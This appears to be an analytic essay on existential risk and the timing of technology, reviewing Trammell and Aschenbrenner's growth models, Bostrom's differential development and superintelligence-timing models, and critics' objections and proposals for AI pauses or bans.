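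If humanity needs 200 years to pass through a stage with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, its chance of surviving that stage is 82%. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at risk and raises the chance to 90%. If humanity stopped partway and stayed there, its chance of lasting 5,000 years would be less than 1%. The argument for moving faster assumes that later technology is safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

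To explain why the danger might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

yearly danger = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they consume. The exponents α and β determine how strongly technology and consumption raise the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society can become safer without getting poorer if it spends all its new wealth on protection.

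While people are poor, they accept new dangers in return for higher consumption. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. The danger therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the name economists use for similar curves in pollution.

The key assumption is the value of γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds as much well-being as going from $10,000 to $20,000, and if γ is higher, the second doubling adds less than the first. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the planner never makes the world safe fast enough to prevent eventual catastrophe.

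In their illustration, γ is 1.5 and the danger today is 0.1% a year, the figure the Stern Review assumes. The danger starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump also created a one-off 2% chance of catastrophe, it would do more harm than good.

### What happens without the assumptions

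The model's result changes if safety measures don't respond to growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable. Humanity then has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough, but no chance if it grows too fast for safety to keep up. They conclude that slowing technology would reduce total risk only if policy failures were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

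Wealth might not make governments more careful. In a forum discussion of an early draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argues that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer during the Cold War while building tens of thousands of warheads. The draft's model assumes a single planner, who would have no rival to fear and so would not have built them. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons people create such dangers.

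Bostrom's view of the future also does not fit well with a γ above 1, which puts a ceiling on how much well-being consumption can provide. He suggested in *Astronomical Waste* that advanced technology might keep turning extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers without those resources becoming much less valuable. If people came to value consumption this way, the model would no longer give a reason to expect them to choose safety.

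Even if γ is above 1, taking a large risk for growth may be a mistake. In a different model, *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that people with such preferences should tolerate very little existential risk from AI, however much it speeds up growth. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, the economist Chad Jones reaches a similar conclusion but finds that people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer.

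Transition risk, the danger that comes from developing new technologies, further weakens the case for speed. Suppose safety policy stays the same. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly danger, the total danger doesn't change, because the same progress takes half as many years. If it quadruples the yearly danger, perhaps because researchers have less time to notice mistakes, the total doubles. Speed is less harmful if a planner responds to it with stricter safety measures, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect ambiguous.

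Stopping completely is safest when all the risk is transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies. In a 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, and so poses state risk, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. That rate may still have a limit, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), because faster growth can raise transition risk by more than it lowers state risk.

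The argument concerns technology as a whole, so it doesn't imply that people should speed up AI or pathogen research in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds only weak evidence that faster science would add much extinction risk, and recommends treating faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals.

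### Whether people could stop

Bostrom told Andersen that technological progress is "a very hard lever to pull", because money, curiosity and many institutions push it forward. Bill Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies because he thought shields against them would not work. He was more hopeful than Bostrom that this could be done, and pointed to arms control for nuclear and biological weapons as a precedent.

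The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a mixed record. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons but set up no inspections. It probably discouraged other countries, but the Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful, signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

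Countries did much better with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Several banned some uses in the late 1970s, and *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the chance of those bans by 5 to 25 percentage points. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have since phased out nearly all production of ozone-destroying chemicals. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, and cheating was easier to detect. When factories in eastern China secretly used a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists noticed it in the atmosphere. A secret weapons laboratory, by contrast, can look like a vaccine plant and leaves no such trace unless something goes wrong.

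Nobody is known to have cloned a human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Many countries ban human cloning, and most people find it repugnant. A Chinese scientist who edited babies' genes went to prison. Grace, who studies the future of AI, finds this restraint notable because genetic changes could give a country an economic advantage, yet countries have held back without a formal agreement. But that advantage would take decades to arrive, so it is much easier to resist than a new weapon or a profitable AI system.

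In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many other technologies that people abandoned. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never went beyond planning. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they mostly remember the weapons that countries built. But some of the abandoned projects were too expensive or unlikely to work, so they are weak evidence that people will give up a technology that is both useful and feasible.

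Grace argues that restraint doesn't always need a global agreement. Funders can support different research, scientists can agree on precautions, and governments can limit the supply of computer chips. People who understand that a machine would probably kill them have no selfish reason to build it. She also argues that a pause can be worthwhile even if it can't last forever. Her argument is a good reply to the claim that slowing AI is impossible, but builders may disagree about the danger, and those who underestimate it most are the least likely to stop.

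Bostrom's worry about unilateral restraint is therefore reasonable. If the most careful companies or countries stop, the careless ones may take the lead. Maas adds that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products, or control by a single institution. Gan points out that advanced AI is easier to restrain in one respect, because it needs large amounts of computing power, which regulators can detect and monitor.

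None of these cases involved stopping technology in general. They suggest that Bostrom is right to predict a general halt would fail, since even narrow bans have needed unusual conditions or have been seriously violated. They also support his exception for particular dangers. Joy and Grace mostly want restraint of that narrower kind, so the case against a general halt does not address much of their argument.

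### Cheaper measures

Bostrom's example of a cheaper measure is a refuge deep underground, with supplies for at least a decade and a quarantined group living there at all times. After a plague, nuclear winter or asteroid impact, they would come out with the tools to start farming. The refuge would be of little use against a permanent world tyranny or a hostile superintelligence, which could find it.

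Bostrom offers the refuge only as an illustration, and thinks that research into existential risks and how to prevent them may currently be the most cost-effective way to reduce them. But he says in the FAQ that people know very little about which measures work or are the best value. A refuge or a research institute is cheaper than stopping technology everywhere. The comparison is much less clear for a narrow ban, such as one on making pathogens more contagious, which might cost little and prevent a disaster from which no refuge could protect the billions of people outside it.

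## Changing the order and timing of inventions

Governments and research funders can seldom stop an invention permanently, but they can often change how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a policy of "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

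Bostrom favoured this policy because he thought nobody could fully enforce a ban on a technology that promised large profits and needed no rare materials or big factories. A few violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage, but a single violation of a ban on robots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. If such robots will be built anyway, people need to have the defence ready first.

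In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more research on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests. He wanted biological weapons and the means of spreading them to come as late as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted countries to deploy defences before many independent powers had offensive weapons.

Suppose a weapon is invented in 2040 and the defence against it in 2060, and each year in between carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 33%. If people delay the weapon by ten years and develop the defence five years sooner, the gap shrinks from twenty years to five and the risk falls to about 10%, even though the weapon is still invented.

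Bostrom restated the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the technologies to speed up also include those that protect people from nature.

### When one invention does both jobs

The policy works only if people can tell protective research from dangerous research, but the same research is often both. Researchers testing whether a vaccine will stop a more contagious virus may have to make that virus first. Research with another aim can also turn out to be dangerous, as when scientists working on pest control created the deadly mousepox strain.

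Bostrom called developments that help attackers and defenders equally "neutral", but made an exception for work done by countries "we identify as responsible", because it gives them a lead over their potential enemies. This exception is hard to defend as a general rule, because nearly every government considers itself responsible, and if they all followed this advice they would start an arms race.

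Bostrom also recommended pursuing information technology, ways of increasing human intelligence, and surveillance as vigorously as possible. He admitted in a note that higher intelligence can make criminals more capable and that dictators can use surveillance, but he thought these technologies worth promoting on balance. He favoured the writer David Brin's idea that the public should be able to watch the agencies that watch them, though a dictator would have no reason to allow this.

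The principle is easier to apply to inventions with little offensive use. Better air filters, for example, would slow the spread of almost any airborne disease, and nobody could use them to start an epidemic.

### Force as a last resort

Slowing a dangerous technology may require surveillance and even force, as well as changes in research funding. Bostrom imagined that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision. Plans for destructive self-copying robots are already online, a reliable defence is much further off, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. He thought the only option would be to limit and monitor the use of assemblers everywhere until the defence was ready. A coalition of states would first try to persuade countries that refused. If that failed, it would threaten or use force against them,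 even if they had not attacked anyone.

He argued that merely going ahead without regulation would be an act of aggression, since it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The coalition should use no more force than necessary, and perhaps compensate the country's people, most of whom would bear little blame. He wanted the public to discuss such cases in advance, because democracies find it hard to act against a danger they haven't yet seen, and the first demonstration of this one might kill everyone.

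The conclusion is hard to reject if you accept every detail of the story, but real governments would have to act on doubtful evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. A country that fears such an attack also has a reason to work faster and in secret. If striking a nuclear power had a 5% chance of starting a war from which civilisation never recovered, the strike would have to reduce other existential risks by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile.

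### Why superintelligence should come early

Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the most likely causes of extinction, yet he also put superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. He reasoned that people will have to face its dangers at some point, and that the sooner it comes, the more it can help against other dangers. It could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous nanorobots and a defence against them. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. It might help, however, if copying human minds into computers is a safer way to reach superintelligence, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

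Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, but a successful superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. The total risk is 19% if nanotechnology comes first and about 11% if superintelligence does. However, the argument assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people build it. If building it early raised its own risk to 20%, the total would be about 21%, and nanotechnology should come first.

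### An operation for a fatal disease

Bostrom's 2026 paper is about timing rather than order, and in it he considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which someone who refuses to play is safe.

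His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. He then supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

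(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

The general version allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after. If life became twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

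### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, when it is safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the danger of a launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the answer is below zero, they should launch at once. These are some of his results, with the starting risk across the top:

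| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years instead of the 31 shown here, but his formula gives 31.) The waits are longest when safety research is slow but still worth waiting for. If it is fast, people soon have most of the benefit. If it achieves nothing, they gain nothing by waiting, so in the top row they launch at a 95% risk.

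The results change a good deal if people value distant years less. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so centuries of extra life are worth much less. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years, and if the risk stays at 50%, the best choice is never to launch.

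Two other changes partly cancel out. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year and the same discount rate, the best wait is 11.3 years. It drops to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch is twice as good, because waiting then postpones something better. It rises back to 8.4 years if extra years are also worth less to people who already expect many, and the risk at launch would still be about 21%. Most people have such preferences to some degree, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

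The model overstates the harm of short delays. It turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths. But 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people who have 40 years left will not die in the next five. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best wait is eight months. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing of the people now alive, the best wait is about eight years if the only aim is to maximise their chance of living to see a successful launch.

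### Whose survival counts

That simpler aim also makes it easier to compare people alive now with humanity as a whole. If m is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, the chance of surviving until a launch at time t and then surviving the launch itself is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p), where p = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Waiting another moment costs m × (1 − p) and gains r × p. The two are equal, and the chance of survival is greatest, when

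p = m / (m + r)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 0.3, or about 26% a year. With Bostrom's death rate of 0.025 a year, individuals should launch AI when the risk reaches 7.7%, after about three years. If humanity's yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.001, it should wait until the risk is 0.33%, which takes about 14 years.

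| Launch | Chance that a person now alive survives | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 80% |
| After 3 years | 85% | 92% |
| After 14 years | 71% | 98% |

The longer wait lowers each living person's chances by about 14 percentage points and raises humanity's by about six. Someone who counts only living people should therefore choose three years, but someone who thinks extinction would also destroy a vast number of future lives should choose 14, and would wait even longer if other dangers were lower.

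Bostrom also notes that, among people alive now, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. In this example, a person with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch immediately, while a healthy 20-year-old should want to wait nearly 15 years, slightly longer than is best for humanity.

Bostrom argues that the best date probably moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off. He rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. He bases this partly on a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

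In a 2002 paper, Bostrom had already called a long delay a disaster for people then alive. A note in the paper added that, if only those people count, the 150,000 deaths a day at that time were part of a disaster already under way. In 2026, he worked out the consequences of this view.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, from a deliberate pause after it is ready. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI is ready, when they can test it directly and use it to help them. He assumes that risk falls during the pause at 70% a year for nearly four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the first 16 months of a pause cut the risk almost in half.

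In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until it arrives. If a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best pause after AGI arrives is just under four months. If that chance is 50%, the best pause is 16 months. If people could also bring AGI forward, then in the 20% case they should build it immediately, pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of about 10%. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

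The advice depends heavily on a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, and the model's rates are assumed rather than measured. The model also leaves out two dangers. Developers who rush may build a more dangerous system than they would have built slowly, and a finished system may cause harm while they are still studying it.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. People can then launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk from 23% to 21%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly. He notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

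Better medicine would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence. If people were confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would harm them less than a ten-year wait does now. Several forum readers complained that the paper does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, or mention preserving the dead by freezing. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good way to make a later arrival better for people alive today, but he thought freezing faces formidable social obstacles and longevity research has been slow so far.

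### What the critics object to

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He finds it strange that Bostrom leaves out future generations after doing so much to make people think about them. Bostrom says he has left them for later work, but Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. A misaligned superintelligence could arrive before the other half of the analysis is published.

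Häggström also objects that the calculation counts years of well-being and ignores most of what people want. Many care what happens after they die. He guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people's answers might depend on how the question was worded. His point about consent is stronger. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but most of humanity would have no say in a launch. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree first. The paper doesn't discuss consent.

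One reader made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, and Bostrom replied that working out the costs and benefits can inform a choice whoever should make it. That is true, but the comparison still fails because a surgery patient risks only their own life, while a failed launch would also kill people who didn't want the launch and prevent all later generations from existing.

Another reader argued that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. The simple model doesn't support that gamble, because with 1,400 years to gain and 40 to lose, the chance of success has to be above 3%, and no alchemist's elixir came close to that. But the objection still applies to any generation that has a 5% chance. By this standard, each would be right to take a 95% risk of being the last.

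The most pointed objection starts from Bostrom's own note that the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. The average in both cases is 42 years, slightly better than 40. Most people would find the second case monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children.

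Bostrom answered that he meant to show only that accepting a 97% risk would increase life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. Bostrom's distinctions are reasons to treat the two bargains differently, but his formulas include neither distinction, so they can't show that either bargain is acceptable.

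The simple model also doesn't account for who benefits. If only half of the survivors got 1,400 years and the others still had 40, the average after a successful launch would be 720 years and the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%, even though half of humanity would be accepting that risk for no benefit. Other readers pointed out that death is the worst outcome in the model, although a powerful AI or the people who controlled it could keep others alive in misery.

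Bostrom wrote in the discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and so worth studying separately. This approach is reasonable, but the result then has to be combined with the other parts, and even a small concession to future generations matters here. In the illustration above, if living people gave up a tenth of their own chance of survival, they could wait about ten years instead of three, and the risk that AI kills everyone would fall from 7.7% to below 1%.

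Häggström and a forum reader expect people to use the paper as an argument for speed and then, when challenged, to retreat to its narrower claims. Bostrom told the forum reader that this was plausible. The paper says that its analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy.

### Proposals to ban or delay superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much longer wait. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban, which Bostrom describes as a treaty with no end date covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research on better algorithms. He thinks they still want people to build superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped to make it safe.

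Much of this disagreement is about facts. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain. In Bostrom's basic model, if the starting risk is 99% and safety doesn't improve, it is also best to wait forever. If safety progress is 1% a year, the best wait is 35 years, or 97 years with a 3% discount rate. Someone who shared their pessimism could therefore support a very long ban while caring only about people now alive.

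In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for a delay until 2040, which is also compatible with Bostrom's formula. In Gan's scenario, which draws on the group's judgements, the risk of losing control of AI is 75%. If losing control meant everyone's death, and safety research reduced the risk by 10% a year, the best wait for living people would be about 13 years, ending in 2039. With a starting risk of 20%, it would be eight months.

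In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* argued in a headline that November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

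Bostrom lists many ways such measures could go wrong. A pause in one country could move the work to less careful developers elsewhere, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. If companies kept making better chips during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A worldwide ban would leave developers fewer places to move to, but it is the most likely to become permanent, and enforcing it might require a global apparatus that could turn totalitarian. It would also raise the question he faced in 2002 of what to do about countries that refuse to join.

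One forum reader dismissed most of Bostrom's list as straw men. For example, a pause in 2023 might have come too early to be useful, but the reader thought a pause in 2026 was much less likely to have that problem. The list is also one-sided, since Bostrom describes in detail how a pause could fail but spends only a few lines on its possible side benefits, such as more money for safety research.

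Bostrom most favours a pause by a developer that is ahead of its rivals and uses some of its lead to take precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says the leaders are only a few months apart, so the pause would have to be short. He also suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle. That could provide the few months' delay that is optimal in his models when the risk is low, but it would be far too short for anyone who thinks the danger is above 50% and safety research is slow.
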